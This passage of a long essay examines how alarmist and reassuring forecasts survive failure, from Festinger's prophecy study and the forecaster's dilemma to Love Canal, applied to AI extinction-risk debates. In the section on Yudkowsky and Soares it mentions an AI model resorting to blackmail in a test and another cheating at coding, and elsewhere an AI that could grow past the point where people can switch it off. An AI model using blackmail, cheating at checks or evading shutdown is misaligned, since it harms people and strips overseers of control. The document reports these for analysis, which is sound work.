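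No saucer came, and early on the 21st Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, members who had been turning reporters away now sought them out and tried to win converts. Festinger explained this change by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with events. Believers who had staked a great deal on the prophecy could ease the discomfort by persuading others that they had been right.

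In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) compared this story with Festinger's recently unsealed papers and concluded that its central claims were false. The group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a physician and Martin's most important follower, sent an announcement of the prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers in August 1954. According to *When Prophecy Fails*, apparently none of them printed it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken wrote in his notes that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

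The observers also influenced what they had come to record. Members called Riecken "Brother Henry" and thought he had a special spiritual rank. On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after he had come back and declared that his doubts were gone. The group soon dissolved. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected saucers to pick her up physically, and she never defended the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

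The archival evidence on recruitment is strong, but the evidence on belief is more open to interpretation because Martin and the Laugheads kept believing in messages from space. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that their commitment to UFOs had deepened despite the failure, and that flaws in the study do less damage to dissonance theory than Kelly supposes. Kelly counts Laughead's later remark, "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", as backtracking. But Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, describes this move as the usual way religious groups rescue a prophecy, by deciding that the event did happen, but invisibly.

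One of Melton's cases suggests why undated prophecies tend to outlast dated ones. In 1814 the English prophet Joanna Southcott, aged 64, announced she would bear a holy child named Shiloh. She died without giving birth. Her follower George Turner said the child had gone straight to heaven and would return in 1820. When Shiloh didn't appear, Turner lost his authority to John Wroe, who said the child would return after a period of testing of no fixed length.

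Melton thought that the test of a failed prophecy usually strengthens a group. Kelly (2025) replies in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that researchers have mostly studied survivors, because groups that collapse leave less behind to study. Even among the published cases, Kelly argues, the most common outcome is the end of the group. Kelly reports that of the five groups Melton had cited as survivors, two fell apart at once, one lost many members and one cannot be traced. In an earlier review, which Aphelis quotes in *If six o’clock rolls around and there are no major earthquakes*, the sociologist Lorne Dawson called the results mixed but found that many groups do survive.

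Later fieldwork gives little support to the claim about recruiting. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden (1962) studied a Pentecostal group whose predicted apocalypse had not happened and found no burst of recruiting. Robert Balch and colleagues (1983) followed a Baha'i sect after a failed prediction and found that it had lost members, conviction and enthusiasm. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions hurt recruitment.

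Dissonance theory doesn't depend on this one case. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones note that Festinger's team expected belief to intensify only under five conditions, including deep conviction and support from fellow believers. But other evidence for the theory has also been challenged. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes an attempt to repeat a 1983 experiment in which students wrote essays in favour of banning alcohol on campus. In the original, students who felt free to refuse changed their opinions more than those who felt forced. The much larger replication found no such difference.

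A failed prophecy therefore seems to weaken most groups, though some survive it. The case of Martin's followers doesn't show that people who still fear a technology after a missed date must be rationalising. Kelly also found that groups did better when they based their prophecies on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than on one person's revelations. If that holds outside religion, forecasts based on respectable science should survive a missed date more easily than Martin's did.

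### Trends, stories and very large losses

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, opens with a prediction that human-level or even superintelligent AI will arrive in the near future if recent advances "continue uninterrupted". If progress stalls, the prediction has not failed, because its condition was not met. With this wording, the forecaster also doesn't have to consider what might interrupt the advances.

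That question matters because many kinds of growth look exponential at first and then level off. On a logistic curve, the standard S-shaped model of growth towards a ceiling, the early exponential trend is only 11% too high at a tenth of the ceiling but 100% too high at half of it. Forecasters can't work out the ceiling from noisy early data, so they have to look for it in physics or economics.

Some forecasters who extend a trend also check whether it can continue. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI examined electricity, chip production, training data and delays inside large computing clusters, and concluded that AI training runs could probably keep growing at their current pace until 2030. Forecasters who extend trends can also fairly complain that their critics often name an obstacle without showing that it will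 stop the trend. Engineers announced the end of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, many times before it slowed. But such a trend supports only a forecast of what a technology will be able to do, so a forecast of harm needs a separate argument.

Authors often present that argument as a story. One of the three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, follows a fictional AI called Sable, and all of *AI 2027* is a story. If events turn out differently, a scenario's author can say that it was only an illustration. By then the detail may have persuaded readers that the outcome is likely, although every added detail makes the whole story less probable.

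Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this mistake, the conjunction fallacy, in professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher figure, which can't be right, because every case that fits the second description also fits the first.

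Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8⁵, or 33%. With ten such steps it is 11%. Scenario writers can still fairly argue that spelling out the steps helps critics find the weak one, and that planners prepare for many events they don't expect to happen.

Sceptics misuse the same arithmetic. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who objects that doomsday scenarios need a long series of conditions, "a failure of which at any point would negate the apocalypse". But a failed step rules out only one scenario, and the catastrophe might happen in another way. If there are three independent routes to it, each with five steps that are each 80% likely, then each route has a 33% chance and the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 70%. If the three routes share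 their first two steps, that chance is 57%.

Splitting a risk into many steps can also lead people to assign each one a modest probability without considering how the earlier steps affect it. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives five stages has probably shown strengths that help with the sixth, so the later chances should have been higher.

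In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the risk from power-seeking AI into six premises and multiplied his estimates of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% to get about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five original estimates by ten percentage points would give 12%. Anyone who uses this method, whether or not they are worried about AI, can change the result a lot with adjustments that seem too small to dispute.

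Other authors don't need a sizeable probability because, as Gowers did, they multiply a tiny one by an enormous loss. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts future generations and conservatively estimates the loss from extinction at 10¹⁶ lives. On that basis, cutting the risk by "a mere one millionth of one percentage point" is worth 100 million lives. Failed forecasts can do little to weaken this argument. If a reader started with a 10% chance of extinction and then learned that the true figure was a million times smaller, the expected loss would still be a billion lives.

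Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can support opposite policies. If there is any chance that advanced AI would save humanity from extinction by some other cause, delaying it also carries an enormous expected loss, and the tiny probabilities on each side are too uncertain to compare. Defenders reply that the argument about AI doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, since Hubinger and Shlegeris give figures of 10% or more, and ordinary prudence justifies acting on risks of that size. They are right if those figures are reliable. When the probability is small and unknown, the multiplication is a better argument for measuring the risk than for drastic action. Astronomers measured the risk from asteroids by cataloguing most of the large ones that come near the Earth, and found none on course to hit it in the next century.

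### Numbers without a model, and agreement without independence

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three possible grounds for a probability such as 10%. The first is a base rate from similar past cases, which an insurer can use. The second is a tested theory, such as the one astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. The third is personal judgement. They argue that forecasts of human extinction by AI rest on the third, because there are no suitable past cases and no tested theory, and they call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

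Reassuring estimates can be just as unsupported. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, one reader put the chance that a single being will dominate all others within ten years below 0.001%, and called this upper bound "just a guess, but I do endorse it". Hubinger's figure for the death of all humans over a similar period is more than 10,000 times as high. Neither forecaster gave a model that anybody could test, so nobody can show that either figure is wrong.

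But people who refuse to state a probability still have to act as if they had one. A government that does nothing about AI treats the risk as small, whether or not it says so, and people who state their probabilities can at least see how far apart they are. Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't claim that the risk is negligible, recommend policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones. This works for cheap measures such as better computer security, but a long halt to AI development would be hard to justify if the risk were negligible, so anyone deciding on one has to estimate the probability.

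Expert agreement might make up for the lack of a model. Yampolskiy reports "a broad consensus" within and beyond the AI safety community about the importance of making AI safe. He cites open letters with thousands of signatures and the growth of research centres, and he describes sceptics as people who dismiss or doubt the community's consensus on superintelligent AI. He also classes most AI researchers as the wrong experts, because knowing how to build AI isn't the same as knowing whether it is safe, and this makes disagreement from outside the community look like ignorance.

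Some of this is reasonable, since patients do trust oncologists over lawyers about cancer. The difficulty is that people often join the AI safety field because they already worry about AI, and afterwards they read the same books and talk to each other. Statisticians have a formula for how much such opinions are worth. If *n* people's errors have an average correlation *r*, their average opinion is as reliable as that of

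*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred experts are worth about two. At 0.1 they are worth nine. Martin made an extreme form of this mistake when two of the psychologists' observers joined her movement with mystical stories. According to the researchers' notes, she took them as "independent confirmation of the whole business".

Panels of sceptics can also have a conflict of interest. In 2009 a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence was "overall skeptical" of radical views about the future of AI. Its members were AI researchers, and Yampolskiy points out that AI researchers' careers and funding depend on AI development continuing. The opinion of someone who gives something up to change sides is more informative. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) report in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential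 Risk* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise the company freely.

### Can anyone test the extinction thesis?

Yudkowsky and Soares base their forecast of extinction on a comparison between AI training and evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, but it produced people who enjoy ice cream, which would have been hard to predict. Developers train AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to improve its score. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this process to produce desires that are just as hard to predict, and they expect a superintelligence with such desires to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

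In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" because it makes no testable predictions about any AI weaker than superintelligence. They have a stake in whether the theory is right, since they run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and say their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

Much of the criticism from Barnett and colleagues concerns how the book treats friendly behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a co-worker's home-made cookies could be part of a plot to poison people. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because nobody repeatedly trained the co-worker to seem generous. But it shows that a theory which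 discounts all good behaviour needs other support.

The book's online appendix offers six pieces of evidence for "alien drives", including an AI model resorting to blackmail in a test, another cheating at coding and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are recognisably human behaviours. Both sides are explaining the list after the fact, so it is poor evidence for either. Which side is right may not matter, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous, as one reader observed in the discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

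The two sides also disagree about the comparison with evolution. Barnett and colleagues argue that natural selection can act only on genes, which contain nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network directly. They conclude that developers should get much closer to what they train for than evolution did. Another reader replied that developers choose a scoring rule and an updating rule, both simple enough to fit into DNA, rather than the individual connections, so their control may be no finer than evolution's. But developers also choose the training data, and evolution had no equivalent.

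Part of the book's case is a counting argument: most possible goals for an AI would be bad for people, so a trained AI will probably have a bad one. The blogger segyges objects in *Counting Arguments and AI* that, by the same reasoning, a phone's autocorrect couldn't work, since most possible corrections are wrong. Autocorrect works because it doesn't pick corrections at random, and training doesn't pick goals at random either. The counting argument therefore needs a further premise about which goals training tends to produce, which researchers could test.

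Some readers in the forum discussion defend the book by arguing that a chain of logic can be good evidence before any experiment is possible, particularly if the dangerous behaviour appears only in very capable systems. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a post on the same forum, accepts the charge that the theory is functionally unfalsifiable and links it to the pessimists' belief that humanity gets only one chance. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves distinguish easy predictions from hard ones, noting that anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. But physicists have tested the theory behind the ice cube prediction many times, while nobody has observed a superintelligence against which to test the book's theory.

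A theory also has to be tested against a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with people who thought powerful AI was centuries away, and events have counted against that view. Longterm Wiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* credits him with winning a bet against Christiano on AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but also records that he once expected the Singularity, a runaway leap in machine intelligence, by 2021. None of this tests Yudkowsky and Soares's theory against the view that equally powerful AI will turn out to be safe.

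Friendly behaviour by current AI systems can slightly favour the optimists over the pessimists, depending on how likely each side thought it was beforehand. If optimists gave it a 99% chance and pessimists 90%, a reader who began undecided should now be 52% confident in the optimists. If pessimists gave it 50%, that confidence should be 66%. Because Yudkowsky and Soares made no clear prediction about such behaviour, critics can assume they would have said 50% and defenders can assume 90%. Barnett and colleagues are therefore right that the book offers little evidence for its certainty. They go too far when they compare its method to theology, because its premise about what training produces can be tested by experiment.

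### Habits that sustain reassurance

Barnett and colleagues also assume that a past trend will continue, without asking what would stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers will get only one try, because every safety method must work on the first AI strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues answer that "most technologies develop incrementally rather than all at once". They expect a long middle stage in which AI, like Microsoft today, is hard to control but can't take over the world, and in which developers find and fix problems.

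The record partly supports the argument that repeated correction makes technology safer. Cars and aeroplanes improved this way, and Barnett and colleagues note that OpenAI's language models became far more obedient from GPT-1 to GPT-5. But correction works only if people notice the fault and survive it. Gradual progress doesn't guarantee that they will, because an AI could become slightly more capable each month and still cross the point at which people can no longer switch it off. A reader in the forum discussion compared this to early humans, who were cleverer than other animals for a long time before they suddenly came to dominate them.

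Past success can lead people to underestimate danger. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers said about 1 in 100. Before that, shuttles had flown 24 times without such a loss. If the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the record was almost no evidence for the managers' estimate.

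Other sceptics protect their conclusion by deciding that each new achievement was never important. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suggested in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion Garry Kasparov, he said, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." His revision was reasonable, because Deep Blue could only play chess, and he had learned something about the game. But if a sceptic does this every time, no achievement can count as evidence of general ability. Sceptics can avoid this problem by naming in advance an achievement that would change their minds. Hofstadter eventually changed his mind, and said in 2023 that the progress of AI terrified him.

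A sceptic can also keep the conclusion and change the reason. Yampolskiy's catalogue of objections includes the claims that superintelligence is impossible, that it is too far off to matter and that it would be benevolent. Different people may hold these views consistently. But someone who moves from the first to the last as machines improve, while staying equally unworried, is doing what Ehrlich did when he kept his message after the famines he predicted did not come.

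Some critics of AI alarm argue that it distracts people from present harms such as misinformation and biased algorithms, without disputing the forecast itself. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, break this argument into premises and a conclusion. One premise is that talk of extinction increases investment in AI. They found no evidence for this and thought ChatGPT had more likely caused both the investment and the worry. Even if every premise were true, the argument would show only that the warning has harmful effects, and a true warning can have those too.

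## Formal models of why alarm is rewarded

Bad arguments for alarm would do less harm if the people who made them lost credibility whenever they were wrong. Statisticians, economists and legal scholars have built models in which forecasters often keep their credibility after being wrong, and can even improve their reputation by overstating a danger.

### Judging forecasts only after a disaster

After the financial crisis of 2008, newspapers sought out the economists who had predicted it and treated them as exceptional forecasters. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people at L'Aquila in Italy, and a court later sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for manslaughter. Prosecutors accused them of false reassurance, but many scientists abroad saw the trial as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake. Higher courts acquitted the scientists and reduced the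 official's sentence.

In both cases people examined the forecasts only because a disaster had happened. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that if everyone judges forecasts this way, always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy. Suppose a disaster strikes in 5 years out of 100. A careful forecaster gives it a 5% chance every year, and an alarmist gives it 90%. Over all 100 years, the careful forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.05 and the alarmist 0.77, where lower is better. In the five disaster years alone, the careful forecaster scores 0.90 and the alarmist 0.01.

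Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the same reversal for forecasts of a quantity, such as inflation. In their simulation each outcome *Y* is the sum of a part that forecasters can predict and a part that nobody can:

*Y* = *μ* + *ε*

Both parts follow a bell curve centered on zero. The predictable part, *μ*, accounts for a third of the variance in outcomes, and luck, *ε*, accounts for the rest. The "perfect" forecaster knows *μ* and forecasts it exactly, which is the best anyone can do. Another forecaster knows only the long-run average and always forecasts zero. The "extremist" knows *μ* but always adds 2.5 to it. The table gives each forecaster's average error over all 10,000 outcomes and over the largest 5%.

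| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist has by far the worst record overall but the best record on the outcomes that people remember, because an outcome usually needs good luck as well as a high *μ* to reach the top 5%. Outcomes in that group average about 2.1, of which only 0.7 was predictable. The perfect forecaster is therefore about 1.4 too low on average, while the extremist, whose forecasts average 3.2, is only 1.1 too high. By selecting the largest outcomes, the auditor also selects for good luck, which offsets much of the extremist's exaggeration.

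Luck matters less when forecasters can predict more. With this amount of exaggeration, the perfect forecaster again scores best by squared error on the largest outcomes once about 40% of the variance is predictable. The dilemma is therefore a problem for subjects that are hard to predict, which surely include catastrophes caused by new technology.

The simplest fix is to score every forecast, including those for years when nothing happened. Someone has to record the forecasts in advance, because few people will look up predictions for an uneventful year afterwards. Auditors can also group cases by what the forecaster said. Outcomes average 1 when the perfect forecaster says 1, but only 0.5 when the extremist says 3, which makes the exaggeration obvious. Grouping by forecast doesn't bias the comparison, because forecasters commit themselves before chance affects the outcome.

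An auditor may still want large outcomes to count for more. Multiplying each score by a weight that depends on the outcome brings the dilemma back, because forecasters can then improve their expected scores by inflating the probability of the outcomes with the most weight. Lerch and colleagues recommend scores that avoid this. One of them scores the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome exceeding each level above a high threshold, and does so on every occasion, including those when nothing extreme happened. With a threshold of 1.64, the perfect forecaster scores 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. These scores work only for people who state probabilities, and Lerch and colleagues see no obvious equivalent for people who give a single figure.

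But weighting can't make up for a shortage of disasters. The forecaster who knows only the long-run average scores 0.019, almost as good as perfect. In further simulations, weighted scores were generally no better than an unweighted score at telling good forecasts from flawed ones. If the catastrophe has never happened, as with human extinction, the auditor has only quiet years to score, and whoever gave the lowest probability always scores best. Scoring every forecast would then reward complacency as reliably as scoring only disasters rewards alarm.

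### When a correct bold forecast is a bad sign

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), the management scholars Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be evidence of poor judgement. Yet someone who alone foresaw a crash seems to know something that others don't.

A small example shows how. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and anything above 2 counts as extreme. Before each outcome, forecasters see a clue, which equals the outcome plus a random error that varies just as much. A careful forecaster allows for the error and forecasts half the value of the clue. An overreactor takes the clue at face value. Over 10,000 forecasts, their expected records are:

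| | Careful forecaster | Overreactor |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme forecasts | 23 | 786 |
| Extreme forecasts that came true | 14 | 145 |
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The overreactor is much less accurate than the other type of forecaster but correctly predicts ten times as many extreme events. If the two types are equally common, someone who has just correctly predicted an extreme event has a 91% chance of being an overreactor. Fang warns in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that people who don't understand this may give "forecaster of the year" awards to "a procession of cranks".

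The argument depends on forecasters differing mainly in judgement. If they all had good judgement but some had better information, those forecasters would make more extreme forecasts, and a correct extreme forecast would be a sign of skill. An extreme forecast from someone known to be careful also deserves attention. In the example, 61% of the careful forecaster's extreme forecasts came true, compared with 18% of the overreactor's.

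Denrell and Fang tested the idea on professional economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation, published in the *Wall Street Journal*. In an interview with the *Harvard Business Review*, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013), Denrell said that the economist who correctly predicted the most extreme events, six in all, had the worst record of the group. That economist's forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. In the pair's laboratory experiments, too, the people whose wild guesses proved right were on average the worst predictors.

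The study covered three years of quarterly forecasts, according to Warwick Business School, where Denrell worked. A hostile review on the trading blog Daily Speculations dates them from mid-2002 to mid-2005 and criticises the study for using so few and such old data. The review reports a correlation of 0.53 between economists' extreme calls and their average error, and objects that people who stray far from the average forecast will naturally have larger errors. But that doesn't follow automatically, since well-informed economists would stray towards the truth. The short period is a more serious weakness, because three years contain only about a dozen quarters and the same few movements in prices and interest rates affected everybody's score.

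Denrell's example shows how little a short record proves. Sung Won Sohn came closest in the last period by predicting high inflation, partly because a Californian jeans maker had told him that it couldn't keep up with demand for jeans at $250 a pair. In the two periods before that, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. But the *Journal* later named him the most accurate economist of 2006 and one of the top five in 2009, according to *How Real a Danger?* (2010), a notice from CSU Channel Islands, where he taught. This might be skill, but by luck alone about four economists in a panel of 55 would reach the top five at least twice in five years.

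Bold forecasters may also be exaggerating on purpose. Denrell chose the *Journal*'s survey because he thought its economists had no incentive to be optimistic, unlike sports pundits, who need viewers. But Mitchell and Pearce's *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (2004) cites work suggesting that professionals may have reasons to make more extreme forecasts than accuracy would justify. Houck's *Evaluating the Rationality of the Forecasts of The Wall Street Journal's Panel* describes a 2002 study in which the economist Owen Lamont found that forecasters often moved further from the consensus as they became established. An economist who copies the consensus will almost never come first out of 55, so a bold forecast can be a sensible way to seek publicity. Feedback about accuracy might help economists who overreact, but those who exaggerate on purpose will continue for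 as long as they benefit from it.

Telling the audience about the problem may not be enough. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people successful companies founded either only by university dropouts or only by graduates, then asked them to bet on a new company. Participants acknowledged that the examples were biased, but those shown dropouts were still 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout's company than those shown graduates.

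### How an alarm can grow without new evidence

An alarm also gains strength as more people repeat it. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explain this through the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event more likely when examples of it come easily to mind. Each repetition makes an alarm easier to recall and so more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade.

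Alarm spreads partly because people who know little about a danger reasonably rely on what others seem to believe. In 1992 Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed mathematically how this can go wrong. Suppose residents announce one after another whether they think a waste dump is dangerous. Each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and each hears the earlier announcements but not the reasons behind them. If the first two say "dangerous", the third should agree even if their own evidence points to "safe", because the earlier announcements outweigh it. Everyone afterwards is in the same position and should also say "dangerous" whatever their own evidence, so the others learn nothing from these later announcements.

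If residents whose evidence is evenly balanced choose at random, the group settles on the wrong answer about 25% of the time, whereas a hundred residents who pooled their evidence would almost never be wrong. A belief formed this way is also fragile, because it rests on the evidence of two or three people no matter how many people hold it.

The other part of a cascade is reputational. People say they are worried, or keep their doubts to themselves, because they don't want to seem callous or stupid. Officials may do this before anyone pressures them, in case the public later decides that a spill was serious. This also misleads people who judge the risk by what others say. If two residents are alarmed and a third hides her doubts by pretending to share their alarm, a fourth hears three alarmed neighbours and no doubters.

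Campaigners can set off a cascade deliberately. Kuran and Sunstein call them "availability entrepreneurs" and note that many believe their own warnings. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, publicised a claim that Alar, a chemical used on apples, would give cancer to about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. It planned to have so many news outlets repeat the message that consumers couldn't avoid it. The US Environmental Protection Agency put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000, but its first correction came after demand for apples had collapsed.

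### Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein's main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned canal there with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. It covered the waste with earth and sold the site to the local school board for $1. Developers later built more than 200 houses nearby. In 1976, after years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed. Officials found carcinogens in basements near the dump, at low levels that the EPA did not consider threatening.

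In June 1978 Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, read alarming reports in the *Niagara Falls Gazette* about the Love Canal chemical dump and began taking a petition door to door. Health officials handed out reassuring test results without explaining them, and residents found the numbers meaningless. That August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and asked pregnant women and children under two to leave. Gibbs asked what the dump would do to everyone else. Governor Hugh Carey, who was fighting a close election, agreed to relocate 239 families.

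In 1980 somebody leaked a study, not yet peer-reviewed, that had found damaged chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. Residents then took two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Jimmy Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress created Superfund, a programme for cleaning up abandoned waste dumps, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to the work. Scientists eventually discredited the chromosome study. Kuran and Sunstein cite later reviews that found no abnormal health trends, and conclude that nobody has proved the contamination, "assuming it occurred", seriously endangered anyone.

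The paper's doubt that contamination occurred is hard to reconcile with the carcinogens it describes in the basements. Its source for the reassuring health reviews is a booklet from the American Council on Science and Health, which has taken money from industry. It also quotes the EPA's 1982 finding of "no evidence of environmental contamination", but that finding applied to the outlying streets, and the agency did find contamination right beside the canal. In 1983 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged that the data could not show whether the outlying area was safe.

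Some researchers did find signs of harm. Nicholas Vianna and Adele Polan reported in *Science* in 1984 that babies born in part of the neighbourhood were more often underweight, especially those born during the years of dumping. A state study completed in 2008 found no overall excess of cancer but more birth defects than in the surrounding county. These findings are not conclusive, because the community was small. If 3% of babies normally have a birth defect, 100 births would include three on average, and a dump that doubled the risk would raise that to about six. But chance alone would produce six or more about 8% of the time, so studies of a few hundred families could easily miss real harm.

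Researchers also disagree about whether Superfund wasted money. Michael Greenstone and Justin Gallagher (2008) found that its clean-ups had little effect on local house prices. But Janet Currie, Greenstone and Enrico Moretti (2011) found that birth defects near the sites fell by roughly a fifth to a quarter after a clean-up.

Kuran and Sunstein anticipate such objections and reply that a reader who thinks the evidence justified the response is disputing one example, not the theory. That is fair, but it limits what the example can prove. Politicians moved hundreds of families from Love Canal during an uproar over a bad study, which is good evidence that fear can exceed what the science supports, but much weaker evidence that the danger was imaginary.

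### Safeguards, and who would run them

Kuran and Sunstein don't want governments to ignore public fear, and they accept that some cascades do good by drawing attention to a neglected danger. They propose ways to slow a cascade while somebody checks the facts, such as requiring outside scientists to review the evidence behind new regulations. The White House budget office moved in this direction in 2004, when it told agencies to obtain peer review of influential scientific information. Review did little good at Love Canal, however. Carey appointed a panel of scientists in 1980 that endorsed none of the reports of serious harm to health, but the relocations and Superfund went ahead. Kuran and Sunstein admit that reviewers may hide their doubts when their names are public, and that experts can be more overconfident than laypeople about things that are hard to predict.

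Their second proposal is a public website that gives the probability of each risk and, where scientists disagree, the opposing arguments. It would also publish anonymous opinion surveys beside signed ones, to reveal views that people keep to themselves. The site would work better for the risk from apples than for the risk from AI. For extinction by AI, it would have to list estimates from the forum reader's 0.001% to Irving's 50%, and a worried visitor would learn mainly that people disagree.

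They also propose a congressional committee that would rank risks and could shift money from small ones to large ones. They point out that tobacco kills about 400,000 Americans a year and that Congress spent billions on waste dumps instead. Such a ranking works when officials can count the deaths, but to rank an extinction risk the committee would first have to choose a probability. An annual risk of 1% would mean about 3.4 million expected American deaths a year, more than eight times as many as from tobacco, while a risk of 0.001% would mean 3,400.

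All these safeguards require someone to decide which cascades are harmful, and Kuran and Sunstein's own judgements show how difficult that is. In 1996 TWA Flight 800 crashed off New York, killing all 230 people on board, and rumours blamed terrorists. President Bill Clinton approved new airport security measures, estimated to cost taxpayers $400 million a year. Kuran and Sunstein argued in 1999 that the measures might cause deaths by pushing travellers onto the roads, and that most would have failed a cost-benefit analysis. They were right to doubt the rumours, since investigators later blamed an explosion in a fuel tank. But two years after their article, hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people. The new measures didn't stop the hijackers, so the attacks don't show that the money was well spent, but they do show that a calculation based on recent crashes would have missed the largest danger.

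Any institution strong enough to stop a false alarm could also stop a true one. Kuran and Sunstein cautiously defend state laws that let food producers sue people who knowingly spread falsehoods about their products, but they concede that the threat of a lawsuit might silence people who know of a real hazard. Such institutions can also delay a response, which does little damage when officials are deciding how to clean up an old dump but could be disastrous if the danger is new and growing.

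### From the models to a particular alarm

The informational model has no built-in bias towards alarm, because residents who copy each other can settle just as easily on "safe" when the dump is dangerous. Kuran and Sunstein describe similar cases, such as people who think global warming is serious but keep quiet for fear of being taken for fanatics. A bias appears only if something favours frightening statements, which can happen without dishonesty. Suppose twenty honest experts estimate a risk, their estimates scatter around the truth on a bell curve, and a reporter always accurately quotes the highest. The published figure will on average be 1.9 standard deviations too high.

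Sincere and sensible people can therefore overstate a danger together, but the models can't show that they have done so in any given case. A dump that really was poisoning children would also produce frightened parents, determined campaigners and months of headlines. To tell the difference, investigators would need to know how many of the alarmed people had evidence of their own. They could also compare what people say publicly with what they say anonymously. If experts gave lower probabilities anonymously, fear for their reputations had probably inflated the public figures. Matching answers would mean the experts were at least sincere, though they might still have copied one another.

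## Field evidence on media, politics, research and AI companies

In models like these, somebody gains from alarm. Researchers have measured some of the gains to news publishers and described those to politicians and scientists. The evidence about AI companies is thinner, and much of it consists of accusations.

### A cycle of panics

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime stories on the radio and in films. She wrote that many took in these stories "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". She also reported that the heaviest consumers were more nervous, slept worse and had poorer health. Americans owned 6,000 radio sets in 1922 and 44 million in 1940.

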